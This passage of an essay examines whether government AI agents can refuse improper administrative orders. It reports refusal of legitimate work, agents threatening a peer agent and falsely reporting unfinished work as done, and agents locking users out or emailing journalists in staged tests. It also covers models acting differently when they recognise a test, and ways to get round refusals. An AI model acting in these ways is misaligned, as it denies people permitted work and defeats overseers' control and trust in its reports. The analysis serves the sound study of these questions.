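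The Pentagon's logistics agency was already running some software bots without supervision by 2021. *Pentagon’s logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021) reported that the agency had put bots into 109 processes since 2018, and that 86 of them needed no human interaction. A bot that follows fixed steps can run for years without making a decision anyone would want to refuse.

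The agency's leaders say they want people to keep making decisions. In February the chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said that bots could do the work of more than a dozen employees but that AI was not yet completely trustworthy. He wanted it to help people decide (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). In July the agency opened a centre to speed up its use of AI. Its deputy director said that AI was never meant to replace staff (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). The director expected employees' fear to be the biggest obstacle.

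An agency can technically keep a promise not to replace serving employees with agents, yet still leave jobs empty when people retire and give their work to agents.

Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that staff elsewhere in the Pentagon have created more than 100,000 agents with tools that require little programming. They use the agents for routine office work on unclassified networks, in about 25,000 sessions a day. Even if every session used a different agent, about three quarters of the agents would be idle on an average day, so they have taken over less work than their number suggests.

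### The Agriculture Department's argument

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called the common advice to keep a human in the loop "untenable". The advice means having a person check or approve what an AI system does, and he said the government did not "have the resources anymore". After cuts to staff and contractors, he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

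According to Will, Rojas wanted agents to have as few privileges and as small a role as possible. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good system for managing risk, had analysed its networks, and had a buffer zone between its internal network and the outside. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously. He wanted vendors to improve their products and the country to agree on some regulation of AI. The report doesn't say that the department already runs agents this way.

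His limits would prevent some disasters, since an agent with few privileges couldn't delete an entire database the way the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS did. But a report after the work is done comes too late for anything the agency can't undo, such as the nine-minute deletion of appeal files. His approach is safest if agents can make only small, reversible changes, which would leave much of an administrator's work to people.

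One official's remark doesn't establish a trend, and Phogat argued for human involvement at the same event. Rojas's reasoning matters because it doesn't depend on agents being good at the job.

### Whether staff leave before agents are ready

The Army says it will give its agents more freedom as they learn. If it follows that plan, test results like those on Incident-Arena should slow the change, because people would still supervise an agent that fails a third of its repairs. Those supervisors would also know the network well enough to take over again.

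To an agency that has already lost its staff, an agent that repairs 60% of faults looks good because the alternative is having nobody. But the agency may no longer have anyone who can tell whether the repairs were sound. If the agent proves too unreliable, the agency can't easily go back, because the people who remembered why the old system had its odd exceptions have left. AWS's agent needs an operator's approval for each change, but this offers little protection when one operator handles hundreds of approvals a day.

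The technical case that people will stay is therefore strongest where leaders care about good service and still have staff to compare with the agents. It is weak where budget cuts have already removed the staff. It may be weaker still under a leader who values control more than reliability, because that leader might accept more failures to get a workforce that doesn't argue.

An agency can also lose much of its capacity to refuse orders while keeping some of its administrators. If it cuts them from 20 to five and uses agents for the rest of the work, each remaining administrator looks after four times as many systems. An administrator who once had 20 minutes to review a change to the payment job may now have five, perhaps too few to open the skip list.

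## Whether today's models refuse improper administrative work

An AI agent would have time to read all 4,000 names on the skip list and compare them with the agency's other files. Whether it would then refuse to apply the list depends partly on its disposition, meaning how a model tends to act across situations because of its training and instructions. Several AI companies have published principles that rule out helping with repression. Researchers have begun to test whether the companies' models follow those principles, though mostly with chat requests and invented office tasks rather than government systems.

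### 138 authoritarian scenarios

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. Some asked for help with mass surveillance or disinformation. Others concerned companies, such as one that wanted to search its users' data for critics and target them.

Hall gave the models no system prompt, the standing instructions an agency would normally write for its agent. Other AI models scored each answer out of five, rotated so that none would judge its own work. A score of four or five counted as resistance, meaning that the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request. When Hall published the results, he still planned to compare a sample of the scores with human ratings.

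The scenarios had six levels of difficulty. The table puts two of them, milder descriptions and mixed aims, in one row.

| Form of the request | How the five models responded |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80% |
| Milder description of the aim, or a harmful aim mixed with a legitimate one | Resistance generally fell, most of all for Grok and DeepSeek |
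| Conversation over several turns | Opus and GPT-5.4 resisted all of them. Grok resisted far fewer than when asked directly, and DeepSeek complied with all |
| Request built around a document | GPT-5.4 resisted all of them and Gemini did well, while Opus did somewhat worse than on direct requests |
| Routine edit to code that has an authoritarian purpose | All five complied with almost all of them |

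The models responded so differently to the direct requests that an agency wanting an obedient model in March 2026 could have picked one. GPT-5.4 declined to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers. Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence, and DeepSeek designed a score that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

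### Routine edits to repressive software

The choice of model made almost no difference on code edits. Hall asked for ordinary improvements to existing software and did little to hide what the software was for. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of social credit scores without questioning its purpose. It also added a request limit to a system that flagged criticism of government officials. Opus 4.6 added logging to software that gave worse answers to people it had classified as critics of a company.

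There were a few exceptions. Opus 4.6 once warned of a "significant concern" but made the edit anyway. Very rarely, it refused, as when asked to improve code that identified political dissidents and targeted them for disruption.

This level is the closest of the six to system administration. Administrators mostly receive small technical tasks, such as fixing a job that fails on Thursdays or speeding up a slow database. The person who assigns the task rarely explains what the whole system is for, and the system would usually still work without the edit. Without explaining his aim, a minister who wants to stop paying his critics can ask the agent to change one setting in the payment job, and later to find out why the job ran slowly.

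Improper orders could be harder for a model to recognize in real administration than in Hall's test. The payment file described earlier contains a line that names `list_0731`, and nothing in the file is authoritarian. The suspension is illegal because of a statute or because of who is on the list, and neither appears in the code. The models in Hall's test could see the purpose of the edits and still made them.

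Hall concluded that models cannot yet evaluate the systems they contribute to. His results could also mean that models recognize what the software does but treat a small repair to it as acceptable. Opus 4.6's warning suggests that this happens at least sometimes. A model that overlooks the software's purpose needs to read more of the code before it starts, while one that recognizes the purpose and continues needs different training or instructions. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking each model, in a separate conversation, what the same software is for.

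Hall was unsure how often models should refuse such work. A request to improve a system that scores citizens could come from an ordinary public service or a repressive one, and the model cannot see the facts that distinguish them. If models refused everything that somebody could misuse, they would be useless to most institutions, and private companies would be telling elected governments which requests are acceptable. Hall wants models to be able to recognize what they are building, and laws, regulations and contracts to determine how they respond.

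### Results for later models

In May 2026, Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, announced that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had begun using the eval to train and test its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". The newsletter reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved on the eval. It also called for more scenarios and for keeping them secret, since a model trained on a test can score well without becoming more careful in general.

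The eval's public dashboard later listed 20 models. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post, copied the dashboard's figures on 20 July 2026. By then the test had nine levels and used 103 scenarios held back for testing.

| Model | Scenarios resisted, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% |
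| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |

The list predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The blog is also a poor source. It gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of zero overall but 100% on direct requests, and those scores cannot both be right. It also reports that Fable 5 refused 91% of requests, but that figure covers only scenarios that Hall considered authoritarian.

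One of the three new levels extends the code test by giving a model a series of coding requests in which the harm emerges gradually. According to the blog Live in the Future, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 95.2% of these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted 81% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted 1 of 21. Another new level, which resembles the skip list, puts the harm in a data file. Opus 4.8 resisted 12 of its 24 scenarios and GLM 5.2 resisted 3. The blog seems to have swapped Fable 5's scores on these two levels, because the numbers of scenarios do not match those for other models, but both scores are above 90%.

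Part of the apparent large improvement since March probably comes from changes in the test. Opus 4.6 made nearly all the single code edits requested in March, but in July it resisted 71.4% of the code scenarios with several requests. Since the model was the same, the new scenarios must have made the purpose easier to see or made refusal seem more appropriate. The blog gives no separate score for single edits, which are the usual form of an administrator's work.

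### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

Hall's scenarios are all requests that he thought a model should resist, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) looked for the opposite mistake, refusing requests that a model shouldn't refuse. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 short messages from people who wanted help breaking a rule. In most, the rule had an obvious defect. The authority that made it might have seized power, the rule might be unfair or applied unfairly, or the person might have a compelling reason for an exception. The remaining messages concerned fair rules, and the researchers expected a model to decline those.

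The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including national governments, military commanders, employers and landlords. An automated filter removed cases in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the answers and was not told which model had written each one. Two people checked 200 of these classifications, and their judgments of whether the model had helped closely matched those of GPT-5.4.

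Models gave usable help in 24.6% of the 19,430 answers about defective rules, compared with 4.2% when the rule was fair. Pattison and colleagues counted the other 75.4% as refusals, including answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer, which some people would call sensible advice. Many of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past computer security. When those requests are excluded, models still withheld help 59.6% of the time.

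Models helped somewhat more often when the authority was illegitimate, at 32.9%. Grok 4 helped people break 58% of the defective rules, but it also helped them break 33.5% of the fair ones, so it was mainly more permissive. The GPT-5.4 models helped break at most 10.8% of the defective rules. Claude and Gemini were best at discussing whether a rule was legitimate, but no model often helped people break defective rules while rarely helping them break fair ones.

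The models' answers about defective rules discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed 57.5% of the time, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. The human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 counted too many answers as including one, so the true share is probably lower.

Suppose an official tells an agency's AI agent to delete the files of people who have appealed against a suspension, and cites a rule on data retention. A technician who suspects the order is illegal asks the same agent to copy the files somewhere safe first, although agency policy forbids unauthorised copies. If the model treats rule-breaking itself as the warning sign, it may help the official and refuse the technician. Neither study tested this combination, but the code edits and the refusals in *Blind Refusal* both suggest that result.

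The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by the technology company Meta, studied how models respond to requests for flyers and poems critical of governments. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), found that models refused 34% of such requests about countries that restrict freedom, compared with 14% for permissive countries. Writing a poem is very different from running a payment system, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that refuses often will refuse improper orders from officials rather than requests from their critics.

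### Refusing legitimate technical work

Models also refuse legitimate work because it resembles hacking. An administrator repairing a server reads its logs, tests its passwords and changes its permissions, and an intruder does many of the same things. In Incident-Arena, the test of agents on broken applications, Fu and colleagues asked only for repairs, but the models sometimes refused on cybersecurity grounds. The researchers retried up to three times, which usually worked, but did not publish how many trials still ended in refusal.

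They did publish counts for a related job, in which they asked four models to read the records of all 3,000 trials and look for signs of cheating.

| Model reading the records | Records it refused to judge |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 696 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 138 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 |

Opus 5.5 refused to judge 23% of the records, even though they came from attempts at ordinary repairs. An inspector who used an AI model for similar work on a government AI agent's logs could lose much of the evidence if the model refused to read it.

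The four models also disagreed about the 2,272 records that all of them did judge. Astra rated 68.3% of them suspicious or worse, while Opus 5 rated only 15% that way. Fu and colleagues do not claim that either was more accurate. An agency that used one model to monitor another could therefore get many warnings or very few, depending on which model it chose as the monitor.

A refusal can also change which model does the work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators for *Agents' Last Exam*, which tests agents on long tasks, reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The model had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Claude Opus 4.8 then took over partway through, and the system noted the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. In a government agency, a model that nobody had tested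 for a task might finish it, and an official who read only the answer would not know about the switch.

False refusals give agencies a practical reason to choose obedient models. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the company's account, quoted in Live in the Future, it wanted to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on its own computers. On the July dashboard, GLM 5.2 resisted only 46.6% of the authoritarian scenarios. An agency with the same urgent need could unintentionally end up with a model that is also more willing to carry out an improper order.

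### When one agent refuses another

In an agency that runs many agents, the instruction may come from another agent. Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, tested how models react when an AI colleague says no. Its Manager Coercion Bench places the tested model in a fictional office at a data company, where it needs a simple piece of work that only another agent, Atlas, can do. Atlas politely declines every time.

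The model can write to Atlas again, report the work as done, or report it as failed. When it writes, it labels the message with one of nine levels of pressure, from a repeated polite request to a threat to Atlas's existence. The model is not instructed to apply pressure. Each model tried ten office tasks three times in each version of the test, for a total of 30 conversations of up to 12 turns each.

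CaML tested six models. In the standard version, the model was a colleague of Atlas with no authority over it. The four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60 conversations and otherwise went no further than describing the task in a new way.

The models made threats more often when they had authority over Atlas. In a version that hid the list of pressure levels, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas in 109 of 240 conversations as colleagues and in 166 of 240 as managers. These numbers are inflated because the scenario says that Atlas will be shut down if the work is not done, so a model that tells Atlas this is passing on a fact as well as making a threat.

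Two of the models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also lied about the result. When they had no way to report failure, each claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the work was complete. When CaML added an option to report failure, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once, but the option did not reduce the threats.

Atlas never gave in, so the test cannot show whether pressure from one agent would break another's refusal. Atlas also had no legal objection to the work. The test does show that many models keep pushing after a refusal without being told to. The analysts at the Social Security Administration gave in to a chief who kept pushing them. An agency could accidentally create the same pressure between its agents by making one of them responsible for getting the work done. An explicit option to report that a task remains undone is easy to add, and it would at least let a person learn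 that an agent had refused.

### Reporting wrongdoing without being asked

Some models have gone further than refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests that placed Claude Opus 4 in invented scenarios where it discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When the model could use a command line and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed evidence to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had also done this, though less readily, and that such reports could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

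Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged misconduct for a wider range of models. Agents from some model families contacted outsiders much more often than those from others. Agents did so more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow. A government agent would normally have all three, so the early scenarios probably overstate how often it would report anything.

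A government could also see such a report as a security breach. The agent in Anthropic's scenarios had no permission to lock anyone out or write to a newspaper.

Refusing orders and exceeding one's authority are different tendencies. An agent refuses when it declines to do what it was told, and it exceeds its authority when it does something nobody permitted, whether or not it has a good reason. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database went well beyond its job without refusing any order, while the models that edited Hall's repressive software did only the job they were given.

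A developer could therefore train an agent to keep strictly to its task without making it any less willing to suspend 4,000 people's payments. Such training might even make the agent less likely to refuse, if it learned not to question the purpose of a task. A record of bold action also doesn't mean that an agent would refuse reliably. Opus 4 contacted outsiders in staged cases of obvious fraud, but a model that the same company released less than a year later made nearly all of Hall's code edits.

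An agency could authorize its AI agents to make some reports. If a statute permitted every government AI agent to notify an inspector general, an agent that did so would be acting within its instructions. The inspector general would have to handle mistaken notices, but the agent would not need to break into a system or choose a newspaper to contact.

### How the models compare with a human administrator

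Of the four parts of refusal capacity, the tests measure recognising and declining an improper order much better than the other two.

The evidence on whether a refusal would last is indirect and mostly discouraging. Incident-Arena's researchers usually got past a mistaken refusal by submitting the same task again, and Hugging Face got past one by switching models. Whoever writes an agent's standing instructions may also be able to weaken its refusals without retraining it. In *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a system prompt with authoritarian content pushed 15 of 17 models towards more authoritarian answers to questionnaires designed for people, short descriptions of concrete situations, and realistic user requests. The study measured expressed attitudes, though, and not work on a computer system.

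| Part of refusal capacity | Evidence from the tests | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an improper order | Models often discuss what is wrong with a rule when a user describes it, but rarely objected to single edits in openly repressive software | Good when someone states the purpose, doubtful when the model has to find it |
| Declining it | Some models resisted every direct authoritarian request and others resisted few. Several also refused proper work | Depends on the choice of model and the form of the request |
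| Making the refusal hard to get round | Repeating a task, changing the model or changing its instructions has worked | Weak |
| Telling someone outside | Opus 4 and some other models did so in staged cases, sometimes by drastic means | Unpredictable, and usually outside the agent's authority |

The table makes the comparison with people look more one-sided than it is. Greg Pearre's refusal at Social Security delayed the order by two days at most. None of these studies gave the same requests to human administrators, so there is no human refusal rate to compare with the models'. Nothing in the tests resembles the resistance of Carmille, who appeared to comply for three years, and a developer who found such behavior in a model would have good reason to train it out.

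### What a realistic test would need

A better test would use a working copy of an agency's systems, with records of invented people. The copy would include the payment job, the deployment pipeline, past tickets, legal advice and correspondence. The agent would have the same privileged access as a real administrative agent, and instructions like those an agency would write. Researchers would then check the database to see who had been paid, since a model can express concern and still make the change.

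Each improper order should be paired with a lawful one that requires the same technical change. For example, the researchers could keep the request to add `list_0731` to the payment job and vary only the surrounding facts.

| What the agency's other files show | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Registrars have confirmed that everyone on the list has died | Make the change |
| A court has ordered the agency to keep paying these people | Decline, and notify whoever the rules name |
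| The agency's lawyers disagree about whether the statute allows the suspension | Pause and ask for a decision from someone with the authority to make it |
| No reason is recorded, and everyone on the list signed the same petition against the minister | Ask for the legal basis, and decline if nobody provides one |

A model that made the change in all four cases would have no capacity to refuse, and the agency could not use one that declined in all four. Lawyers would have to agree beforehand on the right response to each case, and the researchers should report separately on cases where the lawyers disagreed. The researchers could also vary how hard the court order is to find, either attaching it to the ticket or putting it in a folder the agent can open but has no particular reason to.

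The test would need far more lawful tasks than improper ones, because mistakes on lawful work add up quickly. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 changes a year and five of them are improper. Its agent refuses 90% of improper changes and only 1% of lawful ones:

```
improper changes refused:      5 × 0.90 = 4.5
lawful changes refused:    9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
```

About 96% of the refusals would be mistakes. Staff would soon get used to overriding the agent, and would probably override the four or five refusals that mattered too. If the agent refused only 0.1% of lawful changes, it would make about ten mistakes a year, and staff could investigate every refusal. A test with 100 lawful tasks could not reliably distinguish these two agents, since the worse one would mistakenly refuse one task on average and the better one usually none. With 5,000 lawful tasks, the expected numbers of mistaken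 refusals would be 50 and five.

The researchers should also act like an official who wants the change made. After a refusal, they would submit the order again, give it to another agent with the same access, divide it among several agents, and claim the matter was urgent. They would record whether the refusal left a trace that the next agent or a person could see. They would score unauthorized actions separately, so that an agent that locked the minister out of the building would not get the same score as one that declined and left a message.

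Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. DeepSeek was the only model in Manager Coercion Bench whose full reasoning CaML could read, and it showed signs of recognising the test in 10 of 30 conversations. It tended to make its worst threats in those conversations, so a model that suspects a test will not necessarily behave better. Researchers could make recognition less likely by running the agent on routine work for weeks and inserting an improper order on an ordinary day. They would also have to keep the orders secret from developers, because at least one company now trains on Hall's eval.

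Researchers should give human administrators the same tasks, without telling them which orders are improper or that refusals are being counted. Recruiting people would be harder than running models, they would work more slowly, and some would guess the purpose of the study. But if an agent made seven out of ten improper changes it was ordered to make, an agency would need to know how many its current staff would make before it could say the agent was worse.

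## Who decides what the AI will refuse

An agent that declined every improper order in such a test would stay safe only until somebody changed it. The company that built the model could train a new version, the agency could rewrite the agent's instructions, or a minister could tell the agency to buy a different model. Some of these changes take months and attract attention, but others take minutes and nobody outside the agency would know about them.

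Much of the public evidence on who controls refusals comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They disagreed about two limits on military use, and in the lawsuits that followed they had to explain how the Pentagon's version of Claude worked.

### Where a refusal can come from

A developer trains a model on examples and feedback until it tends to decline certain requests. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so copies of the model have the same tendency. The developer may also add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. It may also have a usage policy, a contract in which customers agree not to use the model for certain purposes.

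Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has filters that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a program that gives each prompt a risk score and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, so it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon.

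The agency controls the remaining layers. It writes the agent's standing instructions and chooses the model. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has made the weights public, and run it on its own computers.

| Layer | Who controls it | Would outsiders notice a change? | Could the provider withdraw service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider | Only by testing the model, which is rarely possible with a classified version | It can decline to supply the next version |
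| Filters | The provider, if the model runs on its service | Users may notice a new block, but probably not the removal of an old one | Yes, if the model runs on its service |
| Usage policy | The provider and the customer, by negotiation | Yes, if either publishes the terms | It can end the contract, but first has to learn of a breach |
| Version made for government | The provider, to suit the customer | Probably not | Anthropic can't switch off a copy of Claude Gov that the Pentagon is already running |
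| Agency's instructions | The agency | Only if an employee, auditor or court reveals them | Only if it finds out |
| Another company's model | The agency | Often, through contracts and announcements | The new provider might, on its own terms |
| Open-weight model | The agency | Probably not | No |

An official whose agent declines to add `list_0731` to the payment job would probably try the easiest change first. He could add a line to the agent's instructions saying that the agency's lawyers approve every suspension in advance. If that failed, he could ask the provider to loosen the model's restrictions for his agency, or switch to another model.

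Retraining an open-weight model removes refusals more thoroughly than rewriting its instructions. Engineers collect orders that the model refuses, write answers that carry them out, and adjust the weights until the model gives such answers itself. But the engineers would have to know which refusals they were removing, and any of them could object or call a journalist, whereas an official may be able to rewrite an instruction without involving anyone else.

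### Claude Gov and other models for government

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

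Once the Pentagon is running a copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic can't open it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts resembling real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The tests protect the Pentagon against a supplier that secretly adds refusals, but the Pentagon can also use them to reject a version that refuses more than it wants.

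In one documented case from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. That was sensible for disease researchers, but an agency that wanted to suspend its critics' benefits could make a similar complaint, and a supplier might not be able to tell the difference.

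None of this shows how often Claude Gov refuses, or what it refuses. The researchers tested authoritarian requests on models available to ordinary customers, so the scores may not apply to a government version. The Pentagon has also begun to use other specialised models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early use of "military-tuned" models. Tuning could teach a model military vocabulary or make it refuse less, and an outsider can't tell which from the name.

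### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

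Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

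Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred companies that work for the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for that ban.

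Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. His negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had written the four-page memo that justified it. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Classified military work took much longer. Vincent reported on 11 September that the Pentagon expected to finish moving it by October, about seven months after Trump's order. An agency that depended on an AI agent to run its payment systems would probably need more than a week to replace it, but the Treasury's experience suggests a supplier's refusal may delay a determined government very little.

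### What each side argued

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" because its terms restricted the military more than the law did. He later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation may not have time for that call.

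Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also worried about sabotage. It first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but dropped that argument once it was clear that the company had no access. It then argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a future version.

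Anthropic said it didn't object to particular military operations and that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

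The two sides' arguments about authority therefore depend on how well the law covers the technology. If Congress has considered a kind of surveillance and allowed it, a company that forbids it is replacing the legislature's judgment with its own. If the law doesn't address it because nobody foresaw the technology, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to whoever interprets the law, which within the government usually means the executive's own lawyers.

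Anthropic's limits were also weaker in practice than the argument about a veto implied. The company could neither see the prompts nor stop the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its promise or on somebody to report a breach. An Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier. Michael cited the question as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the department that the company didn't object to that use. Anthropic's ability to notice misuse therefore depended on people talking to each other, as whistleblowing does inside an agency.

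### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), because the two statutes required different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering in military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

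The courts then reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Whose actions can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
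| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give Anthropic proper notice | Violated its right to due process | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the government's measures | The designation stands |

Lin wrote that a company doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit relied on the broader wording of FASCSA, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and did not reject her reading of the older provision. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department "had ample support" for its view of the risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson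 thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Mondaq reports that the D.C. Circuit majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. According to Steptoe, the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC, and the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. By this reasoning, if a company trains its model to refuse improper orders, the government could treat those refusals as a security risk.

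National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise concludes that the government might use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling and asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. FASCSA also covers agencies outside the Pentagon, so the head of a benefits agency might try to exclude a supplier on similar grounds. A court might defer less to a claim about pensions, though, than to one made in wartime.

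### Where the case stood in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

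In the meantime, the FASCSA designation and Lin's injunction against the other measures remained in force. Defence contractors did not have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer told them to in writing. Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a television interview on 20 November. He said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic forbade the use of its software for weapons development and battlefield management. Lin had found that the company was insisting on only two limits by the end of the negotiations.

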